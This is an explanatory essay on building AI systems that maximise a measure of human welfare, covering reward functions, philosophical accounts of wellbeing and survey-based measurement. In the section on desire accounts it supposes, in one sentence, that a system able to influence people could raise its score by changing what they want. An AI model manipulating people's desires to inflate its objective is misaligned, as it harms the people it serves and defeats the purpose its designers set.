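# Welfare as an objective for AI, and whether machines can reproduce human moral judgement

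## What it means to give a machine a welfare objective

A welfare objective is a number that represents how well people's lives are going, which designers build or train an AI system to make as large as possible. Welfare, or wellbeing, means what is good for a person in itself. A welfare objective combines two older lines of work. Philosophers and economists have long argued about what makes a life go well and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and computer scientists have methods for finding the action that scores highest on a quantity they can write down. A different approach trains the system to judge cases as people do, without measuring welfare.

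### Objectives and optimisation

An objective is the quantity that a system's designers want to make as large or as small as possible, and optimisation is the search for the option that does so. UBC's *Introduction to Optimization* (2017), a set of lecture notes for a machine learning course at the University of British Columbia, starts with minimising the function f(x) = (x − a)² + b. A square is never negative, so the function is smallest when x equals a, and its value there is b. The notes distinguish the best score, b, from the choice that achieves it, a. Similarly, a navigation app scores every route in minutes and shows the driver the fastest. If that route passes a school at closing time, this doesn't affect the result unless somebody has included it in the formula.

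Large commercial systems have the same structure. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from an organisation whose funding members include Facebook and Google, describes the objective function as code that scores each output a system might produce. For a news feed, the outputs are orderings of posts, and the posts with the best scores go to the top.

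In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, the designer attaches a number called a reward to each experience, and the system learns to behave so that the rewards accumulate. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Its meaning comes from how the rewards together rank behaviour, and that ranking depends on how the designer adds them up. Someone who writes a welfare objective therefore chooses a rule for adding rewards as well as the rewards themselves. For example, a plan that earns rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 on four successive days totals 5, so it ranks below a plan that earns nothing for three days and 5.2 on the fourth. But if each day's delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, a common method called discounting, the first plan is worth 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.92, or about 4.02, and the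 second only about 3.79, so the first ranks higher.

### Why an optimiser needs a ranking

An optimiser has to choose among whatever options it meets, so it must be able to compare any two of them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five conditions, four of which come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One of the four is completeness, which requires that for any two prospects, either one is better than the other or they tie. Another is transitivity, which rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

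A ranking of outcomes is enough when the outcome of every option is certain. When outcomes depend on chance, the system also needs scores that show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose it must choose between a middling outcome for sure and a coin toss between the best outcome and the worst. If the best, middling and worst outcomes score 10, 6 and 0, the sure outcome is the better choice, because the coin toss averages 5. If they score 10, 4 and 0, the coin toss is better, although the ranking is the same.

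People often choose between options without ranking them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, use the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that resist comparison. On Chang's account, a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass, and the same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Someone who goes for the walk need not think that walks are better than breakfasts, or that the two are equally good. A designer who writes a reward function rules this attitude out, because completeness requires that one option be better or that both be equally good.

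Even if a choice reveals a ranking, as an economist might argue, it covers only one pair of options on one morning. Completeness requires a ranking of every pair, including those nobody has ever faced. Abel and colleagues note that the game theorist Robert Aumann was already criticising completeness in 1962 for how much it required of the person who holds the preferences. A machine needs a score only if it optimises, so not every machine needs a complete ranking. A lift that uses a fixed rule to decide the order of its stops has no score to maximise, and designers can also give a system constraints or a logical condition to satisfy.

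Even a clear rule can be impossible to express as a reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the system's present state. Abel and Ho restate an earlier theorem that, for some divisions of behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, no such reward ranks everything acceptable above everything unacceptable. Suppose a delivery robot drives down two roads in turn and may keep left on both or right on both, but may not switch. L1 and R1 are the rewards for the left and right sides of the first road, and L2 and R2 are those for the second. The acceptable trips earn L1 + L2 and R1 + R2, while the unacceptable ones earn L1 + R2 and R1 + L2. Both pairs add up to the same total, so whatever rewards the designer picks, the two acceptable trips cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. The designer could fix this by having the robot's state record which side it took on the first road,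 but someone has to notice that the fix is needed.

### Two routes

One way to build a system that treats people well is to have it maximise a measure of their welfare, which is a procedure that assigns numbers to how well each person is doing. The designer decides what welfare is, finds a way to measure it, chooses how to combine different people's numbers into one ranking of outcomes, and has the system pick the highest-ranked outcome.

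The other route is to copy human moral judgement: people's decisions about what is right or wrong in a case, and for which reasons. Here the designer collects cases together with the verdicts that people gave, and trains the system until its verdicts match theirs, with luck on new cases too. Training of this sort also needs a score, so optimisation does not go away. What the score counts is agreement. A system that matches 90 human verdicts out of 100 does better than one that matches 80, whatever happens to anybody's welfare. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a system on people's ratings of its outputs, has something of both routes.)

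Measuring welfare can correct people's judgement. If a popular policy makes lives worse, a good measure will show it, while a system that faithfully copies popular judgement will repeat the mistake. But the designer needs a defensible account of welfare and a trustworthy measure before the system can do anything, and the system will give no weight to whatever the measure omits. A system that copies judgement needs neither the account nor the measure. It can learn the weight that people give to promises, or to what someone deserves, without anyone having to define those things. However, people disagree, so the designer has to choose whose judgements it copies.

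### Welfare, welfarism and proxies

Welfare is a narrower idea than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes what is good for a person from moral and aesthetic value. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but that doesn't settle whether giving it was good for the donor. Heathwood (2010), in a chapter of *The Routledge Companion to Ethics*, draws the same distinction by noting that the wicked sometimes prosper and bad things happen to good people. Welfare also excludes what is useful only as a means. A bus pass is good for a pensioner because it takes her to see a friend, and the time with the friend is a better candidate for something good in itself. Rival accounts of welfare disagree about whether that time is good because she enjoys it, because she wanted it, or because friendship belongs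 on a list of goods.

A person's welfare can be high or low at a given moment or over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two lives with equal total welfare, one that starts badly and improves and another that gets worse. Some philosophers hold that the improving life is better. This complicates measurement, because surveying each person only once cannot distinguish between the two lives.

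Welfarism is the view that welfare is the only thing that is valuable in itself. If a town is deciding whether to pull down an old bridge, a welfarist considers the welfare of the walkers who enjoy it, the drivers it delays and the residents who would miss it, and nothing else. Some welfarists want the largest total welfare, while others give extra weight to people who are badly off, but both groups can claim to care only about welfare. The view has most difficulty with cases like deserved punishment. If a punishment harms the offender and benefits nobody, not even by deterring others, a welfarist has no reason to support it, yet many people think that justice can require it.

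A designer can use a welfare objective without being a welfarist, for example by letting the system raise welfare only within fixed limits on privacy. A system with no such limits, and only a welfare score in its objective, will choose as though welfarism were true. Some writers on AI would accept that. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that democracy, education and economic growth matter because of their effect on people's lived experience, and that wellbeing is therefore the right basis for judging AI. The essay concedes that there is no consensus on what wellbeing is, but proposes using imperfect measures anyway, because people have always pursued good lives without an agreed theory of them.

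That makes the choice of numbers important, and most available numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the thing one wants. The daily count on a step counter is a proxy for fitness. It is easy to read and related to fitness, but anyone can raise it by shaking the device. Companies have used proxies such as time on site because software records minutes automatically, whereas a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship is, according to The Gradient, hard to measure from inside one app. Once a proxy becomes a target, it tends to become a worse guide to what it stands for, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

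Facebook's changes to its news feed, announced around the start of 2018, show how many steps can separate welfare from the objective a system optimises. According to the Partnership on AI post, Mark Zuckerberg cited research that using social media to connect with people one cares about can be good for wellbeing, and told his product teams to aim for more "meaningful social interactions". The company surveyed a panel of thousands of users to find out which interactions were meaningful, built a model to predict such interactions, and used the predictions to rank posts. So the feed optimised a prediction of survey answers about interactions that research had linked to wellbeing. Facebook estimated that a related change to its video product cut time on the site by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, which suggests that the objective had changed. The post reports finding no public account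 of whether users were better off.

Researchers who want a closer measure of welfare usually ask people directly. According to the Partnership on AI post, many surveys are built around a single question about how satisfied people currently are with their life as a whole. People often answer with a number from 0 to 10.

### Ordinal and interval scales

How a system may use such answers depends on the kind of scale they form. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may have led the runner-up by a minute or by a stride. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Its zero is still a convention, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at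 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

The psychologist Stevens (1946) drew the distinction in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* and concluded from it that an average needs an interval scale, because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between numbers. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, gives an example with the hardness of minerals, where a mineral ranks above any that it can scratch. One group of minerals has hardness 2, 3 and 4, another has 3, 3 and 3, and both average 3. Only the order of these numbers carries information, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. Replacing each number n with 2 to the power n keeps the order but breaks the tie, even though the minerals are the same. The first group becomes 4, 8 and 16, which average about 9.3, and the second becomes 8, 8 and 8, which average 8.

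Psychologists, economists and medical researchers routinely average ordinal scales. Stevens himself saw no reason to ban this, because it often gives useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Larroulet Philippi thinks the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. A researcher may know that the steps are unequal but that none is as much as three times the size of another. That is less than an interval scale requires, but much more than the order alone. Researchers could well have this kind of partial knowledge about life satisfaction scales.

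This matters in practice for an optimiser. A computer will average finishing places in a race as easily as temperatures, and it gives no error message when the gaps between the numbers are meaningless.

### Two programmes and three people

The later calculations use a small example. A system has to fund one of two programmes, A or B, and cannot split the money. The choice affects three people, whose life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 is as follows.

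| | Now | Under programme A | Under programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Cy | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Programme A raises Ann by two points and changes nothing for the others. Programme B leaves Ann at her current level of 2, so the subtraction in her row shows a two-point difference between the programmes. Programme B also raises Ben by two points and Cy by one.

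A system on the first route needs a rule for ranking the columns, and some assurance that a point means the same at 2 as at 8, and the same for Ann as for Cy. A system on the second route needs information about what people would say about the case, and they might first ask for facts missing from the table, such as why Ann is at 2 or whether anyone has promised Ben the money.

The steps follow the order in which a designer on the first route would face them: choosing an account of welfare, measuring one person's welfare, comparing and adding welfare across people, writing or learning the objective, and checking whether users are better off. The next steps cover moral verdicts, fairness and empathy, the parts of human judgement that a machine might reproduce. The last step is to decide what a system should do when one programme has the higher welfare score but the other is judged morally better.

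## Choosing what counts as welfare

Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three types: hedonism, desire accounts and objective lists. These have similar implications for most lives, because people who have friends and good health tend to want both and to enjoy them. They conflict when the things a person enjoys, the things they want and the goods on the list differ. An AI system would also need to observe different things depending on which account it used.

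### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonism is the view that a person's welfare is the balance of her pleasant experiences over her unpleasant ones. These pleasures include the enjoyment of solving a problem or helping a friend, as well as of eating a good meal. Money and health are good for someone only to the extent that they improve her experiences. The best argument for the view is that a person with toothache needs no theory to know that the pain is bad for her, and it's hard to name anything other than pleasure and pain that is so plainly good or bad to the person who has it. Hedonism also puts every good thing on one scale, which suits an optimiser.

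A hedonist system would have to measure how pleasant or unpleasant each experience is and how long it lasts. It would multiply the two and add up the results, so an hour at 6 followed by half an hour at −2 would come to 6 − 1 = 5. The hardest objection to hedonism arises because the system would not need to check whether the experiences were of anything real.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate someone's brain to give her any experience she wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank. He asked whether one should plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality when presented with the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*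 points out that their preference doesn't prove that reality is good for them, just as the popularity of wealth doesn't prove that everyone should value it. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about living in reality because it is good for them.

The refusals may have other explanations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, for example by doubting that the machine would work as promised. Some mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are, may also have affected the answers. To test for it, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010, asking people to imagine that they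 had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Only 3 of 24 chose to leave when reality meant a maximum-security prison, while half did when it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations.

De Brigard's stories are also biased, because in them the machine is the status quo. Weijers therefore wrote one about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55 per cent of respondents thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers concluded that the case gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine offers Boris far more pleasure, so someone can think reality is good for him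 and still think a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally enjoyable, and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

This result is weaker than it looks. A hedonist should answer that the two lives are equally good, but the survey didn't offer that option. Rowland replies that people also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That helps, but it doesn't deal with what philosophers call the freebie problem. When the pleasures are equal, people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of hedonism, and reality is worth one extra point of welfare if hedonism is false. Reality then has an expected gain of 0.05 points, so even this near-hedonist should choose it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest another distortion. A life in reality can help other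 people, so it may seem better for Boris when it is only morally better.

The experiments greatly weaken Nozick's argument, which textbooks used to present as decisive. Even so, a purely hedonist objective gives no weight to reality, while many people seem to give it some and to be willing to trade it for enough pleasure.

### Desire accounts and adaptive preferences

On a desire account, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows it. Many parents would rather have a living, happy child they wrongly believe is dead than a dead child they wrongly believe is alive. The first situation is then better for these parents, even though they would feel happier in the second. The account also explains why most people should stay out of Nozick's machine, since they want real friends and achievements, but it implies that the few who want only pleasant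 experiences should plug in.

The best argument for desire accounts is that each person has authority over her own good. If a violinist prefers a demanding career to an easier and more pleasant one, a hedonist may have to conclude that she is wrong about what is good for her, but a desire theorist does not.

The simplest desire account of welfare counts the desires people actually have. But a man may want a sandwich only because he doesn't know it contains something he is allergic to. Informed-desire accounts therefore count what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Many theorists also restrict the account to desires about one's own life. Without such a limit, a person who wants the galaxy to contain an even number of stars is better off if it does.

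A system built on actual desires would have to learn what people want and how strongly, then check whether those desires are met, even when that depends on facts the people will never discover. A system built on informed desires would have to predict what people would want under conditions that never arise. Nobody can observe those desires directly, so the designer would have no simple way to check the predictions.

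The hardest objection concerns adaptive preferences, which are desires that people have adjusted to what they can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the problem prominent. Suppose a woman grows up in a place where girls don't go to school. She has four modest desires and satisfies them all. With schooling, she would have had ten desires and satisfied seven. If the system measures welfare by the share of desires satisfied, schooling would have lowered her score from 100 to 70 per cent. If it subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones, she scores 4 either way, because 7 − 3 = 4, so neither method counts schooling as a benefit to her.

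Adding up satisfied desires to measure welfare favours giving people new desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit's example is an always-available drug that creates a strong craving every morning. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so this measure counts addiction as a benefit. A system able to influence people could raise its score by changing what they want without changing anything else in their lives.

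Desire theorists can reply that only informed desires count, and that the woman would want an education if she knew what it was like. She might, but someone who has spent decades adjusting to a narrow life may learn all the facts and still not want to leave it. Desire theorists could also require desires to have formed under fair conditions. But deciding which conditions are fair seems to require a view about what people ought to be free to want, which is close to having a list of goods.

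Another reply is to count only desires the person has in every outcome being compared. This excludes the craving for the drug, but it also excludes desires that come from ordinary changes of mind. A child who wants to be a firefighter may grow into an adult who would rather teach, and the rule would count the child's wish but not the adult's.

Parfit also described a global version of the desire account, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. This version doesn't favour a life of addiction, even if each craving is easily satisfied, because few people want to live that way. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that accounts based on life satisfaction always give the same results as this global version. If that's right, a question about life satisfaction is closer to a desire account than to hedonism. Such a question doesn't solve the problem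 of adaptation, since the woman who never went to school may be satisfied with her life.

### Objective lists and paternalism

Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Lists commonly include happiness, loving relationships, achievement, knowledge and creativity. The best argument for this view is that it fits what people believe about cases that are difficult for the other accounts to explain. The woman without schooling is missing something valuable even if she doesn't want it, and a person in Nozick's machine is missing real friendships. List theorists can also explain why someone is better off after replacing an addiction with an interest in music, even when both are equally easy to satisfy.

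A system with such an objective would observe facts about people's lives, including their friendships, knowledge and achievements. Some of these facts are easier to check than feelings, but the designer also has to choose which items to include and how to weight them. Hersch (2016), in *Measuring Well-Being for Public Policy; Doing without Theory*, a philosophy dissertation, notes that if the goods on a list have no common measure, nobody can maximise them all at once. The designer then faces the problem of completeness again, and any weights that solve it are the designer's own choice.

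Critics say lists are paternalistic because they let other people decide what is good for someone. A hermit, for example, may deny that friends would do him any good. List theorists reply that believing something is good for the hermit doesn't give anyone permission to force it on him. They can also list autonomy as well as happiness, and unwanted company would damage both.

If a system acts on a score, whether this reply succeeds depends on the numbers. Suppose company adds 3 points for friendship but takes away 2 points for the hermit's lost autonomy and happiness. The total rises by 1, so the system sends visitors. If company takes away 4 points instead, the total falls by 1 and the system leaves him alone. Designers can also forbid coercion outright, but then the list alone no longer determines what the system does.

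Some philosophers prefer a hybrid account, on which an item on the list benefits a person only if she appreciates it. Friends would then benefit the hermit only if he came to value them. This makes the account much less paternalistic, but education wouldn't benefit the woman until she valued it either, so the account loses part of what made lists attractive.

### One evening, three rankings

The accounts can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose Dana spends three hours every evening on a video app. She enjoys it but wishes she used it less. She could cut down to one hour and spend the other two quietly at home, as she would like to. Or she could spend those two hours at a neighbourhood choir, where she would make friends and learn to sing, though she would rather keep her evenings to herself.

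The numbers are invented. An hour on the app gives Dana 6 units of pleasure, a quiet hour at home 4, and an hour at the choir 3. Her wish to use the app for no more than an hour has strength 5, and her wish to keep her evenings to herself has strength 3. The desire score adds the strengths of the wishes that come true and subtracts the strengths of those that don't. The list score includes pleasure and adds 10 points for the friendships and the singing.

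| | Pleasure | Desires | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours on the app | 18 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 18 |
| One hour on the app, two at home | 6 + 8 = 14 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 14 |
| One hour on the app, two at the choir | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 12 + 10 = 22 |

A hedonist picks the app, a desire theorist the quiet evening and a list theorist the choir. The desire theorist's choice depends on which of Dana's desires the designer counts. At eleven at night she wants another video, and a system that prioritises that desire would keep playing videos. An informed-desire theorist might choose the choir, if Dana would want to go once she knew how much she would grow to like it.

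A majority vote across the accounts doesn't settle the ranking. The app beats the quiet evening by two accounts to one, the quiet evening beats the choir by two to one, and the choir beats the app by two to one. This cycle violates transitivity. Adding up the columns doesn't settle the ranking either, because pleasure and desire have no common unit. If the designer doubled every number in one column, the order within that column would stay the same, but a different option could have the highest total.

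### Whether a designer can stay neutral

A designer may prefer not to choose between theories of wellbeing. Reasonable people disagree about the good life, and officials who base policy on one theory of it impose their own view on everyone else. A company with millions of users does the same if it bases its product on one theory. Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that a neutral account must cover wellbeing as a whole, help people choose between policies, and not rely on any theory of what wellbeing consists in. He argues that every attempt so far has failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

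The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposed treating people's preferences as evidence of their welfare, without claiming that welfare consists in satisfying them. As Hersch describes the proposal, a choice is evidence of what benefits someone when she has true beliefs about her options, judges competently what is good for her, and is choosing for her own benefit. Hausman relies on platitudes about wellbeing, rather than a theory, to tell when these conditions hold. Dana opens the app every night, but the platitudes give us good reason to doubt that this choice reflects competent judgement about her own good, because she wants to use the app less.

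Hersch objects that the same platitudes can support other measures. Suppose that Dana's honest hourly mood reports favour the app, but her calm and well-informed choice on Sunday morning favours quiet evenings. Both are respectable evidence, and Hausman's account gives no way to choose between them, although a designer most needs help when measures conflict. In other cases no measure meets the account's conditions, and the designer has nothing to go on. The objection still allows preferences to count as evidence of welfare.

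Haybron and Tiberius (2015) argue in *Well-Being Policy* that respect for persons forbids policymakers to assume any view of wellbeing. Policy should promote what its beneficiaries see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. It relies on people's personal welfare values, which are the values they see as bearing on their own wellbeing. These are more robust than passing preferences. If Dana values time to herself, that counts for more than her urge to watch another video. Haybron and Tiberius accept that people's values can be mistaken, but they think nobody has a better way of finding out what is good for people.

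Hersch considers this the most promising attempt at neutrality, but thinks it also fails. The policymaker has to separate a person's values about her own welfare from her other values, and Hersch argues that only a theory of welfare can do that. For example, a father may care deeply about his daughter's career, but it isn't obvious whether her success is good for him or simply something he wants for her. One could let the father decide, which seems to be in the spirit of the proposal. But he may have no settled answer, and any answer he gives may depend on whether the person wording the question chooses to ask about happiness, satisfaction or a good life.

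Haybron and Tiberius also observe that the major theories of welfare agree in practice on what matters most for most people, and they confine their account to those areas. Hersch grants that their account avoids his objection within those areas. A system that only helped people stay healthy and keep their friends might never need to go beyond them, but a system that decided how Dana spent her evening would have to.

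Hersch gives up full neutrality and proposes a compromise meant to guide policy. Under this proposal, wellbeing consists of endorsed veridical experiences, meaning experiences of something real that the person approves of having. If Dana endorses one hour on the app and the time at home, but not the longer session or the choir, the quiet evening scores 14 and the other two options score 6 each. This is a reasonable answer, and the proposal also rules out Nozick's machine. But it leaves out pleasures that Dana has but doesn't endorse, which a hedonist would count. It also leaves out benefits that people never experience, which a desire theorist would count, such as the survival of a child whose parents believe the child is dead. Nor does it deal with adaptive preferences, since people can endorse a life they have learned to put up with.

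Some researchers leave the theory to philosophers and use data to choose measures of welfare, looking for ones that correlate in sensible ways with health, income and other things that matter to people. Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, replies that measures often disagree, and that better instruments will remove only some of the disagreement. The rest arises because researchers are trying to measure different things. If one measures feelings and another measures people's judgements about their lives, both measures can be accurate and still give different answers, and more data won't show which of them is measuring welfare.

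The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks scientists should stop trying to keep values out of the study of well-being. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2016), she calls a statement such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a mixed claim, because it reports an empirical relation but one of its terms depends on a judgement about what is good for people. Psychologists make that judgement when they choose to measure emotions, life satisfaction or flourishing (a combination of strengths such as competence and a sense of meaning), even if they are only following the custom of their field.

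The philosopher Ernest Nagel had suggested keeping such judgements outside science. A researcher would say only that if wellbeing is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it, and would leave others to decide whether wellbeing is life satisfaction. Alexandrova rejects this approach. It would also be of little use to the designer of an optimiser, because a system that has to act on a conditional result must assume that the condition holds. Alexandrova instead offers three rules: make the value judgements in a measure explicit, check whether the results survive disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned. In Dana's case the results do not survive disagreement, since each account puts a different option first, so the designer would have to ask users like her.

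In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, Alexandrova (2017) also argues that philosophers have spent too much effort on general theories that withstand every counterexample. She wants them to work out what wellbeing is in particular circumstances. A measure for small children might cover play and attachment to their carers, while one for patients with chronic pain might cover sleep and mobility, and neither would need to apply to everyone.

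Hersch agrees that this is enough for most purposes. A health minister can compare treatments without knowing how health compares with education, but a prime minister who divides the budget between them needs an account of wellbeing overall. Likewise, the designer of a sleep app can use a measure made for people who sleep badly. But an AI system that has to choose between a clinic and a school must compare what each does for people's lives, which requires a position on what welfare is.

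## Measuring how well one person is doing

A designer who has chosen an account of welfare still needs a numerical measure of how well people are doing. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described one more than two centuries ago, but he could not say how to put a number on the strength of a feeling. Everyone who has devised a measure since has had to deal with that problem.

### Bentham's calculus

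In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham (1789) listed seven features that make a pleasure or pain matter more or less. Four are how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind won't. Extent is the number of people who feel the pleasure or pain. To judge an act, a legislator adds up the pleasures it brings one person, subtracts the pains, and repeats this for everyone else affected. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do the full calculation before every decision, but he thought people's judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it.

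Most of these features have obvious units. Suppose a woman plans an hour's swim a year from now, with an 80 per cent chance of good weather. Her expected swimming time is 60 × 0.8 = 48 minutes. Bentham discounted distant pleasures at the market rate of interest, so at 5 per cent the 48 minutes count as about 46. To compare the swim with an evening at the opera, she also needs to know how intense each pleasure is, but intensity has no unit. Bentham wrote in 1822 that intensity was "not susceptible of precise expression", unlike the other features (Warke 2000, *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*).

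Warke goes further and argues that Bentham thought different kinds of pleasure had no common unit. The evidence is mixed. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) quotes a manuscript in which Bentham contrasts money, which divides into countable parts, with pleasure and pain, which don't. But it also quotes his remark that pleasures make up happiness as pence make up a pound. In another manuscript, Bentham proposed money as the measure of pleasures and pains, including those that money doesn't cause. This would measure the woman's pleasure in the swim by the most she would pay for it. But if she lost her job, she might pay less for the same swim and enjoy it just as much.

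### Life satisfaction questions

With the most common modern instrument, people do the weighing themselves. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* recommends the question "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). People take about 30 seconds to answer, and the number they choose is the score. Longer versions combine the answers to several questions. An article from the podcast Hear This Idea, based on an interview with Anna Alexandrova, describes the psychologist Ed Diener's Satisfaction with Life Scale. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal".

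These questions suit the global version of the desire account, but for a hedonist they are only a proxy. The Happier Lives Institute is mainly interested in happiness but accepts life satisfaction as a substitute because researchers have collected far more data on it. Alexandrova warns that a satisfaction score summarises how well someone thinks she is doing but doesn't show what she thinks matters. Someone who cares about justice in her town may give the same answer whether or not the town is just.

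To test a question's reliability, researchers ask the same people again later and correlate the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means that people kept exactly the same relative positions, and 0 means that the first answers were no guide to the second. The Happier Lives Institute, citing a 2013 OECD review, reports that the correlation for single-question measures of life satisfaction is usually between 0.5 and 0.7 over periods from a day to two weeks. One study in the review found a correlation of 0.65 over a year.

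This is good enough for comparing large groups but poor for judging one person. Suppose answers in a population have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test-retest correlation is 0.6, and nobody's life has changed between the two surveys. The random error in a single answer then has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 1.3 points, and the error in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 1.8. In the earlier example, programme A raises Ann from 2 to 4. Her two answers alone would not give a system strong evidence that her life had changed. With 100 people in Ann's position, the error in the average change would be only about 0.2 points.

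Some errors don't average out. If a survey asks about people's marriages just before it asks about their lives, many may still be thinking about their marriages when they answer the second question. People may also change how they use the scale. A man who answers 4 soon after becoming disabled and 6 two years later may have adapted to his disability, or he may have started comparing himself with other disabled people. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people aren't only changing how they use the scale, because then they would seem to adapt to everything. They adapt to some events more than others, and less to severe disability than to mild. This is good evidence that adaptation is partly real, but it doesn't show that people's use of the scale stays fixed, because they could also change it more after some events than after others.

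### Experience sampling and day reconstruction

A hedonist would rather know how people feel from moment to moment. In experience sampling, a phone or beeper prompts people at intervals during the day to record how they feel and often what they are doing. In day reconstruction, people spend about 40 minutes dividing the previous day into episodes, such as the journey to work or lunch with a colleague, and rating their feelings in each one. Researchers can then combine the ratings as a hedonist would, by multiplying each by the length of its episode and adding them up. The Happier Lives Institute calls experience sampling the "gold standard" for measuring happiness, and reports that day reconstruction gives comparable results with less trouble for participants.

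The OECD reports test-retest correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 over two weeks for measures of feeling. Some of this instability reflects real change, because people feel better in some weeks than in others. Both methods also have biases. People are likely to ignore a prompt when they are driving, arguing or absorbed in something, so the moments they miss differ from the ones they record. Day reconstruction avoids the interruptions but relies on memory, though only of the day before.

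Feelings and life satisfaction follow different patterns. The Happier Lives Institute quotes a summary by Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone, who found that education is strongly related to life satisfaction but unrelated to daily feelings, and that only daily feelings vary with the day of the week. A system aiming to raise life satisfaction might therefore spend more on schools than one aiming to improve people's moods. The institute thinks it is unclear how often the choice of measure would change priorities in practice.

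### Values for states of health

Health economists often need to compare treatments that improve life with treatments that lengthen it. To do this, they score states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. They have two well-known ways of finding each state's score.

In the standard gamble, an interviewer asks someone to choose between living in a given state of health for certain and taking a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them. The interviewer changes the odds until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens when the treatment has an 85 per cent chance of success, the health state has a value of 0.85. The method comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory.

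In the time trade-off, people choose between a longer life in a given health state and a shorter one in full health. If someone thinks ten years with severe back pain are as good as eight healthy years, each year with the pain has a value of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Ten such years count as 10 × 0.8 = 8 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, the unit that many health services use to compare treatments.

Both methods suit desire accounts, because the number comes from what people would choose. Researchers have generally found moderate to high test-retest correlations over a few weeks, and lower ones over longer periods. The same person can give the same state different values under the two methods, because each has a known bias that comes from what people give up. In the gamble, many people dislike any risk of death and accept only very good odds, which pushes the value of the state up. In the time trade-off,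 someone who cares less about the distant future will readily give up years at the end of her life, which pushes the value down.

A more serious problem is that the people answering are often healthy and have to imagine the illness. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) describes two errors people make when predicting their own experience. They underestimate how far they would adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are currently thinking about. Someone who has just heard a description of life in a wheelchair thinks about the wheelchair, while a person who uses one spends much of the day thinking about other things. Interviewing patients removes the need to imagine the illness, but patients may have lowered their expectations, which is the problem of adaptive preferences again.

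### Inferring welfare from behaviour and text

Researchers can also measure welfare without asking people anything. Alexandrova describes how twentieth-century economists came to treat spending as a measure of welfare. They reasoned that people buy what they prefer, and that someone who can afford more can satisfy more preferences. The researcher records how much money a person earns or spends. This method suits desire accounts of welfare, and it is cheap because shops and banks already keep the records.

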